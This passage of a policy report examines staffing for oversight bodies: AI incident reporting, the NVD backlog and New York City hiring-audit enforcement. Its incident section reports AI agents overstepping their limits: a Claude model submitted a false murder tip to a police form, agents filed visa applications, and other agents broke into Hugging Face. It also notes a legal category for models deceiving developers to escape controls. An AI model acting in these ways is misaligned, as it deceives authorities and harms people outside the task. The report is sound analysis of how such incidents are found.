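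These are real strengths, and the cybersecurity expertise suits this year's incidents. But the panel is only advisory and did not meet until summer 2026, and Christoph thinks few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the staff shortage is particularly acute for expertise on AI agents, the kind of system behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn. He said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes.

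The open letter to EU leaders says that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check those claims, including the results of the companies' own evaluations. The Office now has the legal right to run such checks, and its safety unit has about 38 people to do them.

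## Reporting systems for AI incidents

Like most regulators, the EU's AI Office depends on others to tell it when something goes wrong. California also requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Researchers and volunteers were collecting accounts of AI failures from the news years before these laws.

In all these systems, a report goes through five steps before anyone outside can learn from it. Software can help, but each step needs people.

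| Step | What people have to do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search logs, or notice the harm | No report exists |
| Filing | Decide that the event counts, write it up, clear it with lawyers | The company knows, but the authority doesn't |
| Sorting | Merge duplicates, judge severity, choose what to examine | Urgent reports wait among trivial ones |
| Investigation | Obtain records, question those involved, find the cause | The cause stays unknown |
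| Publication | Remove confidential details and explain the lesson | Other companies can repeat the mistake |

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

In one case from July 2026, detection took far longer than any other step. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on random webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description near a real street named on the page. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting a form.

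| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because their email system had marked the notification as spam. That protected the murder investigation, but it also meant nobody at the department could alert Anthropic.

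Anthropic found the tip only because it was searching old test records. It had begun in July with cybersecurity tests, where it discovered the break-ins at three organisations, and had reasonably left lower-risk tests until last. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, staff noticed the gap while preparing transcripts for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, the same review would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 90 full-time staff.

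By 9 September the wider search had found nothing else as serious as the break-ins. The police tip was discovered 19 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates such cases as much less severe, so the two findings don't conflict. But software that is good at spotting break-ins may miss a false statement in a public form, and people have to decide what else it should look for.

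According to press reports that Novaknown cites, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, 19 of them in August. If Anthropic had found the tip in July, it might have checked its other form-filling tests in time to prevent most of these submissions.

Anthropic says the impact was minimal and that it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They have a good argument about the last nine days, because Anthropic knew enough on 28 September to stop the test and could have sent a short warning that day, but a warning then would not have prevented the first 72 days of delay.

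### Two collections built from the news

The best-known public record of incidents is the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes starting work on it in late 2018, inspired by how aviation and nuclear power learn from accidents. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether to accept it under a growing set of rules, then link accepted reports to others about the same event and add labels.

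McGregor's slides from a May 2026 NIST workshop put the total at 6,173 reports. The number of incidents is much lower because several articles often cover the same one. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five each. Some editorial questions have no clear answer, such as whether a series of similar scams is one incident or many. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues conclude from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

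The database numbers its incidents in order. The numbers in Atherton's quarterly roundups, and the newest one on the AI Incident Database homepage in mid-November, give the recent pace:

| Period | New incidents | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

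The monthly pace of new entries rose by nearly 80% in a year, but many of them describe old events. Of the first 119 dated incidents in the batch from May to July 2026, 47 happened before 2026. One was the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023, which was added more than three years later. By contrast, an autonomous bus's collision with a wall in Japan on 9 November 2026 was in the database within about a week. The late entries suggest a backlog, though its size is unknown.

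The database is short of money. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that hosting costs jumped in December 2025 because traffic had outgrown the servers' free capacity. In November alone, visitors had transferred enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. More traffic doesn't in itself bring in money, so the database is looking for sponsors among companies that sell risk and compliance services. McGregor prefers this to charity because he thinks philanthropic money suits new projects better than maintenance. Sponsors would get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship could pay for more editors, but they would have to make sure that sponsors didn't influence which harms count. Neither of McGregor's posts says how many editors there are or how many submissions are waiting.

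The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to do the work that editors do for the database. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the monitor, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out the incidents and sorts them by country, industry, severity and type of harm.

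This takes far less editing time per event and produces much larger numbers. At the start of 2026, the OECD's monthly count was about twelve times the AI Incident Database's. Researchers who looked for harm to workers found 600 incidents in the OECD's monitor and only 57 in the database. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* warns that the main collections define incidents and harms in conflicting ways, which makes them hard to compare. The OECD's monitor also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet.

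Automatic sorting of incident reports still needs checking. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which eight language models and two experts independently classified reports from the AI Incident Database. The tracker normally relies on the models alone, so the trial tested whether they sort incidents as consistently as people do. Such trials take much less expert time than reading every report, but someone has to repeat them when the models or the kinds of incident change.

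### Why news counts also measure press attention

Both collections miss harms that nobody writes about, and some that people do write about. Roughly,

count = harmful events × share that gets published × share that the collection picks up.

The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, which may mean that there were 55% more harmful events. But there could equally have been 1,000 events each year, if the share that reached the database rose from 23.3% to 36.2%. Nobody can tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

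The editors' choices also affect which incidents get recorded. Reports of fake videos before Kosovo's election in June 2026 led Atherton to search local coverage and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens. The search was still worthwhile because it found incidents the international press had mostly ignored.

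Some harms are also much easier to discover than others. Judges write public rulings when lawyers cite cases that an AI system made up, and at least nine of the 148 incidents concern errors in court documents. Only five concern jobs, prices or the profiling of individuals. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program usually has no way of knowing that the program made a mistake, or even that the employer used it.

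To correct for the general rise in reporting about AI, the OECD looks at each theme's share of the coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' shares grow, some shrink and others come and go. But a theme's share can still grow just because journalists have become more interested in it.

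### What the laws require

Mandatory reports should be less dependent on the press, because the company itself has to come forward. The main laws set these terms:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
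| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Generally 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | The market surveillance authority where it happened |

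SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

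The EU's wider definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

California's SB 53 has such high thresholds that it did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the event that has since dominated the debate (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, calls the narrower scope a mistake. The Philadelphia tip almost certainly also falls outside the law, because it injured nobody and created no catastrophic risk.

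Even a broader law would have done little to shorten the delay in Philadelphia. These deadlines all start when the company discovers the incident or decides that it happened. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit. Neither limit would have covered the 72 days before Anthropic found it. A law could address that earlier delay only by requiring companies to search their logs within a set time.

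### How many reports have arrived

There seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports any of the four duties has produced or how many staff handle them. New York's duty has not begun. In the EU, Article 73 will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The AI Office has received reports on this summer's break-ins, but its roughly 38 safety staff also have much other work.

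California's first official figures should come soon. The state's page for the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report to the legislature starting 1 January 2027 and shows none filed so far. Each annual report will describe the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous one, so if the office falls behind, the total may leave out incident reports it has received but not yet reviewed.

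The law allows the office some triage. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. It must also run a confidential channel for large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only staff who need to know may see reports about internal use, so the office can't easily borrow staff from elsewhere when many reports arrive at once.

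With definitions this narrow, California may receive only a few reports a year, but each could take a great deal of work. A developer's report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. That is enough to open a file but not to establish why a model behaved as it did. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to be reasonably sure that the four break-ins were the only ones. An office would need specialists and access to the logs to check such a conclusion, even for a single report.

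More reporting duties are on the way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with an incident-reporting law. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Congress, H.R. 9333 would define kinds of incident and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor supports the bill's voluntary starting point but says the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share reports at scale does not yet exist.

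### Aviation's system for near misses

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. It receives more than 100,000 reports a year, while the AI Incident Database would add about 720 incidents a year at its latest pace.

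Two analysts read each aviation report within three working days. They look for urgent hazards, which they can pass straight to the FAA or an airport, and decide which reports deserve closer study. Only a minority receive a full analysis, in which an analyst codes the details, may phone the person who filed the report, and removes anything that could identify them before publication.

NASA doesn't fully analyse every report, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of the two readers needs five minutes per report and one person can work 1,700 hours a year. Reading 100,000 reports a year would then take about 16,700 hours, or about ten people. If a full analysis took three hours, doing one for every report would require about 176 people. These times are assumptions, not NASA's figures. A small office can therefore read a very large number of reports if it doesn't try to investigate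 them all.

The aviation system also gives people a reason to report their mistakes. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. AI companies have almost the opposite incentive because, as McGregor points out, a company's frank account of how its product hurt someone may become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. McGregor therefore expects companies to be reluctant to document harms at all, and advises their lawyers to turn what they learn into engineering requirements.

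Hiring more analysts would not fix that. But protection from penalties would probably increase reports sharply, and an office that offered it without staff ready to read them would soon have a backlog.

### Are unread reports worth collecting?

Some people would rather limit reporting until government offices can handle the reports. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which they already have procedures, and to add other harms only after building the capacity to deal with them. An unread report can't warn anyone, and the incident's cause gets harder to find as companies delete logs and staff leave. Companies also spend time writing reports, and may put less care into the next one if nobody responds.

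Yet shallow records have some value. *From Incidents to Insights* accepts the criticism that news stories contain too little about technical causes, but uses them to study how developers, users, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure. A handful of thorough investigations could not support such a study. A sudden rise in one type of report can also show an office where to look, even before anyone knows the cause.

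Incident counts can show a trend only if the method of collecting them stays the same. Mandatory reports are more consistent than news coverage in this respect, because a legal definition changes less than editors' interests. But the number of reports still depends on how hard companies search for incidents. If Anthropic's wider log searches become normal practice, reported incidents will rise even if models behave no worse.

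An office with too few analysts to study every report can learn more by analysing a random sample. Suppose it receives 2,000 reports in a year and can analyse 200 in full. If it picks the 200 at random and 10% of all the reports share a certain cause, its estimate of that share will usually be within about four percentage points. It could detect a rise from 10% to 20% the next year, but not one from 10% to 12%. If it analysed the 200 most dramatic reports instead, it would learn little about the other 1,800.

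Sampling cannot replace the quick first reading that NASA's analysts give every report. If one report in 2,000 described a sign of an approaching catastrophe, a random sample of 200 would have only a one in ten chance of including it.

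## The US database of software vulnerabilities

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the US government's public record of security flaws in software and hardware. Most of these flaws have nothing to do with AI, but the database works much like an incident-reporting system and, unlike the AI incident collections, has a queue that outsiders can count. In 2026, AI tools were finding flaws much faster than people had, and the number of new reports more than doubled.

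### What the analysts add

Software makers and security researchers report flaws to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each flaw a number. NIST, the agency that also houses the government's AI testing centre, copies every new CVE record into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within about an hour. Contract analysts then "enrich" the record. They score the flaw's severity, classify its cause, add references, and list the affected products and versions, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

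The product list takes analysts the most time, and together with severity scores it takes up about 80% of their time. It is probably also the most useful part, because analysts write it in a standard format that security software can compare with what a company has installed. Without it, somebody at the company has to read the record and check by hand.

In *VDB Woes*, a blog series about vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) names two main difficulties. The time each analysis takes determines the size of the team, and users keep asking for more detail, faster.

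### The contract lapse of February 2024

Until 2024, the analysts generally kept up. Then, in February, their contract lapsed and work almost stopped.

NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that their contractor could not compete for the renewal, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the firm in January 2021. They did not sign a new contract until May 2024, 22 months later, and the new analysts were not fully trained until that November.

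The database also lost about half its funding. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023 and gave nothing in 2024. The inspector general says the responsible division chief was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST says the division did ask and received one-off sums of $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Even by NIST's account, these sums replaced only a little over half of CISA's contribution each year. NIST's leaders did not move money to the new contract until more than a month after the work had stopped.

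### The promise to clear the backlog by September

In May 2024 NIST announced it would clear the backlog by the end of September. At the start of June about 13,000 flaws were waiting. The inspector general calculated that NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet the date. NIST had never worked nearly that fast, and through the end of 2025 it did not process more than 5,000 in any month. Even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300 a month, which would have cleared the backlog around mid-November.

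By the end of September 2024 the backlog had grown. By the end of 2025 NIST had set no new date for clearing it, and its latest public update on the backlog was more than nine months old.

| Period | Contract and staff | New flaws a month | Analysed a month | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | Experienced contractor | About as many as NIST analysed | At most about 2,400 on average | Small |
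| February to May 2024 | Contract lapses; new one signed in May | Not known | Almost none | About 13,000 |
| June to September 2024 | New analysts in training | About 2,950 | Fewer than arrived | More than 13,000 |
| 2025 | Trained team, faster target from May | About 4,000 | About 3,500 | More than 27,000 |
| January to August 2026 | Selective analysis from April | 5,045, rising to 10,740 | Not known | NIST takes the old backlog off its schedule |

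Some of these rates are estimates. Under the inspector general's target, clearing 13,000 flaws in four months would have taken 3,250 of the 6,200 a month, leaving the 2,950. The 2,400 is based on NIST's statement that its 2025 total was 45% higher than in any earlier year.

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives 48,150 new flaws for 2025, a figure from the tracking site CVE.ICU. NIST says it enriched nearly 42,000 that year, so it fell about 6,150 short even in its most productive year. Subtracting this shortfall from the backlog at the end of 2025 suggests that about 21,000 flaws were already waiting when the year began.

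### Was growth to blame?

NIST's lawyers objected that the inspector general had left out AI. They wrote that the contract lapsed just as AI came into wide use and people were discovering many more flaws.

This explanation doesn't fit the numbers for 2024 or 2025. At 5,300 flaws a month, a full team would have processed 63,600 in 2025, about 15,000 more than arrived, and cleared most of the backlog. That rate is an estimate that NIST never reached, so it may be optimistic. But NIST had also assigned the analysts to other tasks, such as answering emails, while the backlog grew.

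Some of the work was unnecessary too. In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme, which did nearly the same work as NIST's, but NIST's system could not credit data to CISA until March 2025. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 activities that both agencies had carried out on the same flaws. The direct cost of this duplication was only about $200,000, or less than $10 per activity.

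The inspector general also questioned whether NIST needed to score flaws that somebody else had already scored. In a test, two of three specialists assessed each of 69 flaws, and their assessments matched exactly for only eight. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and double-check every score. Ending the duplicate scoring would free about $400,000 a year, less than a quarter of the money still missing in 2025.

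From 2026, the growth in published flaws became a problem by itself. The 5,045 flaws published in January would have taken almost all of a full team's time, and the number published in August was twice what such a team could handle. Poor planning and lost funding created the backlog, and growth then made it unrealistic to clear.

### What NIST stopped analysing

On 15 April 2026, NIST announced that it would no longer try to enrich the entry for every flaw (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws that CISA lists as ones attackers have used and flaws in critical software (SecurityWeek, *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*), as well as flaws in software that the federal government uses (Tenable, *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment*).

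| Record | What NIST does now |
|---|---|
| Flaw that meets the criteria | Analyses it |
| Any other new flaw | Lists it as "lowest priority" and analyses it only if a user asks and staff have time |
| Backlogged flaw from before 1 March 2026 | Moves it to "Not Scheduled" and may return to it later |
| Flaw that already has a severity score | Does not routinely add its own |
| Record that changes after analysis | Looks again only if the change matters |

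The third rule removed the old backlog from the queue without analysis. NIST acknowledged this and said it had been unable to clear the backlog.

There is a good case for analysing flaws selectively, because the security company VulnCheck finds that attackers use only about 1.4% of those published, a share that has stayed stable as the total has risen. But CISA's catalogue lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, so a dangerous flaw in less prominent software may get no analysis before then. Analysts also have less time to catch up, as VulnCheck's median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

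NIST was sometimes slow to enrich even the flaws it put first, those in CISA's catalogue. The inspector general checked 226 flaws added to the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025, and considered one working day a reasonable time for enriching them. NIST took longer for 34% of them.

### Who fills the gap

Users are more likely to lack a flaw's product list than its severity score. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws included a score, and CISA scored the flaws that arrived without one. CISA stopped making product lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long, so NIST is now the only government source of them. Some software makers try to supply the lists, but even large ones struggle with NIST's format, so analysts often have to redo them. NIST is building a tool that would let outsiders contribute entries directly.

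Commercial suppliers fill part of the gap. Tenable says its security checks and scores do not depend on the NVD, which is useful to its customers but also helps it sell its service. Organisations that can't pay for such a service have to do more of the analysis themselves. The inspector general surveyed security professionals who had protested to Congress in April 2024 about the slowdown. Three-quarters of respondents relied on the database less than before, but 80% still thought it offered data they could not get elsewhere. Other users may be more content, since the survey covered only known critics.

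CISA has also tried to make defenders less dependent on severity scores. A June 2026 directive tells federal agencies to set repair deadlines based partly on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers already use the flaw. In September, CISA published a framework for improving CVE data, according to Mascellino (2026), *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. NIST has less information to add when submitters provide complete records.

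### The surge of 2026

NIST designed its new rules when submissions were nearly a third higher than the year before. Growth then became much faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, a doubling in about seven months. NIST's last new team took six months to train, and at this rate of growth the workload would rise by about 80% in that time.

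Forecasts of how many flaws would be recorded in 2026 kept proving too low. In May the inspector general projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast 66,000, but the count passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Late that month, Greig cited a new projection of 96,000 by the end of December, but CVE.ICU had already counted 97,664 by 14 November. If NIST had still been trying to analyse every flaw at its 2025 pace, about 61,000 of those would have joined the backlog.

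The monthly figures are less certain than the yearly total. In *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, Gooding (2026) found that MITRE, which maintains the CVE programme, had put wrong publication dates on most of its own recent records.

The surge also affects the flaws that NIST still wants to analyse. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Many of these are probably in software that meets NIST's criteria. If so, the number of flaws NIST prioritises may be growing faster than the total, and NIST will have to narrow its rules again or find more capacity.

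### How much of the growth comes from AI

The number of reported flaws was rising long before AI could find many of them. The inspector general's projection of 60,000 for 2026 was nearly ten times the figure a decade earlier, which means growth of about 25% a year. Some of that growth came from there being more software to examine. The CVE programme also changed its rules to let more organisations issue CVE numbers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, attributes part of the growth in records to this change but does not say how much.

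If flaws keep arriving at their average pace for the year to mid-November, the 2026 total will be roughly 112,000, or 64,000 more than in 2025. If the whole year had grown by a third, as the first quarter did, the increase would have been only about 16,000. So about three-quarters of this year's increase is above what the first-quarter growth rate would have produced. The timing suggests a possible link to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April and gives software companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to find flaws in their own code.

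AI's share could be smaller than three-quarters, because the new part also includes large batches from a few vendors and any further growth from more organisations issuing CVE numbers. It could also be larger, because AI tools had probably found some of the flaws in the first quarter. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence that AI accounts for more than half of this year's growth, but nobody can check this by counting CVE records, because a record need not state whether AI found the flaw.

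Counting only flaws credited to an AI company gives a much lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. This greatly understates AI's contribution because it leaves out everyone else who searches code with AI tools. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that Anthropic's public list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

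NIST may soon have more work. In early November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings on its list and had published 7,349 of them. The remaining 30,600 or so are equal to nearly two-thirds of the number of flaws published in 2025. Many will never get a CVE number. Some are duplicates, and the open-source project curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about its code. But somebody has to read a report before rejecting it, and open-source projects often have fewer people for this than NIST does. Since October, curl has accepted reports of minor flaws only in public, where more volunteers can help assess them.

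### Could AI do the analysis?

In August, NIST asked the public how to automate more of the database and use AI in it, with replies due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Automation is the obvious way to keep up with a workload that AI is increasing, because software can handle twice as many records without twice as many analysts.

The little evidence so far is mixed. When the inspector general's office repeated its severity test with an AI model, the scores were about as inconsistent as the specialists'. This single test of an unnamed model does not show that AI is worse than people at the job. Product lists look like a better place to start, because they take more time than scores and depend less on judgement, since a reviewer can check a product's name and version against the maker's records.

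## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

The agency that enforces New York City's law on hiring software received only two complaints in two years. Unlike NIST, which could count the flaws it had not analysed, the agency had almost nothing to count. It had reviewed only companies that had published their audits, yet state auditors who checked its work found problems it had missed.

### What Local Law 144 requires

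The city passed Local Law 144 in December 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion, if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Software meets that condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as an interviewer's opinion. The job must be tied to an office in the city. Software that only searches for people who might apply is exempt.

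Before using such a tool, an employer needs a bias audit less than a year old and must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws forbid discrimination.

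The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software maker, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. But nobody approves the auditors, whereas national authorities in the EU approve certifiers, and the draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would license auditors of frontier developers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

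The law therefore gave most of the testing to private firms that employers pay. The department only had to check that the audits existed and met the rules, which should have taken far fewer staff than testing the tools itself.

### What a bias audit computes

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 did not state their sex:

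| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 136 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Not stated | 100 | 0 | 0% | not calculated |

By a rule of thumb that US regulators and courts have long used, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, so this tool looks acceptable at 0.85. But if all 100 people in the last row were women, the women's selection rate would be 27.2% and their ratio 0.68. A reviewer who looks only at the ratios would miss this problem. The city's rules forbid auditors from estimating the missing data, but require the summary to include the number of people in the unknown category.

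The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, this rule removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

### A search of 391 employers

The law created no central register of audits, so anyone counting them has to search employers' websites. In September 2023 Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could name only five companies with published results. *Null Compliance* reports that a search a month earlier had found 14 such employers.

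The researchers then organised a larger search, in which 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The employers were chosen at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. Like careful job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but they did not apply for jobs. The researchers checked everything the students found and asked employers to correct mistakes, which produced two more audits.

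| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It would be a mistake to read this as 373 violations. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". Under the city's rules, they have quite different legal consequences:

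| Why a search might find nothing | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit done but kept the result private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
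| It posted the documents where the students could not find them | Perhaps, if they were too well hidden |

Employers can easily decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Two employers can use identical software, yet only one needs an audit because the other says it gives the score less weight than an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

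Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help somebody sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail that test. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore poor evidence that hiring tools are fair, though this doesn't prove that employers hide bad results on a large scale.

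The search is limited because it took place within the first five months of enforcement. Cornell graduates also mostly enter professional jobs, so retailers or warehouses may behave differently. But publication was slow elsewhere too. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

### Two complaints in two years

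In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and repeated one of its compliance checks. They called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

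The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). To find out why, the auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and nine never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The instructions for complaining online were also unclear.

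Misdirected calls can explain only a small part of the shortage of complaints. If three-quarters of all complaints had been misdirected, the two that arrived would imply a total of about eight, still very few for a city with millions of workers.

A bigger problem is that applicants usually learn about a tool only from the notice the employer must give them, so when an employer ignores the law, the people who might complain don't know about the tool. The department nevertheless asks people to include the tool's name and type in their complaint. The complaint system works best against employers that give notice but break another part of the law.

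### One problem or seventeen

The department once reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 cases. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

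These were potential violations, and several may involve the same company, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had also chosen an easy group to check, because it took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. This excluded employers that had not published an audit.

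*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows such checks and that the department rarely made them. The Comptroller's reading is more convincing, since the department had already reviewed 32 companies without a complaint to prompt it. The auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and software makers that the law might cover, which the department had not routinely done.

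### Expertise the department didn't use

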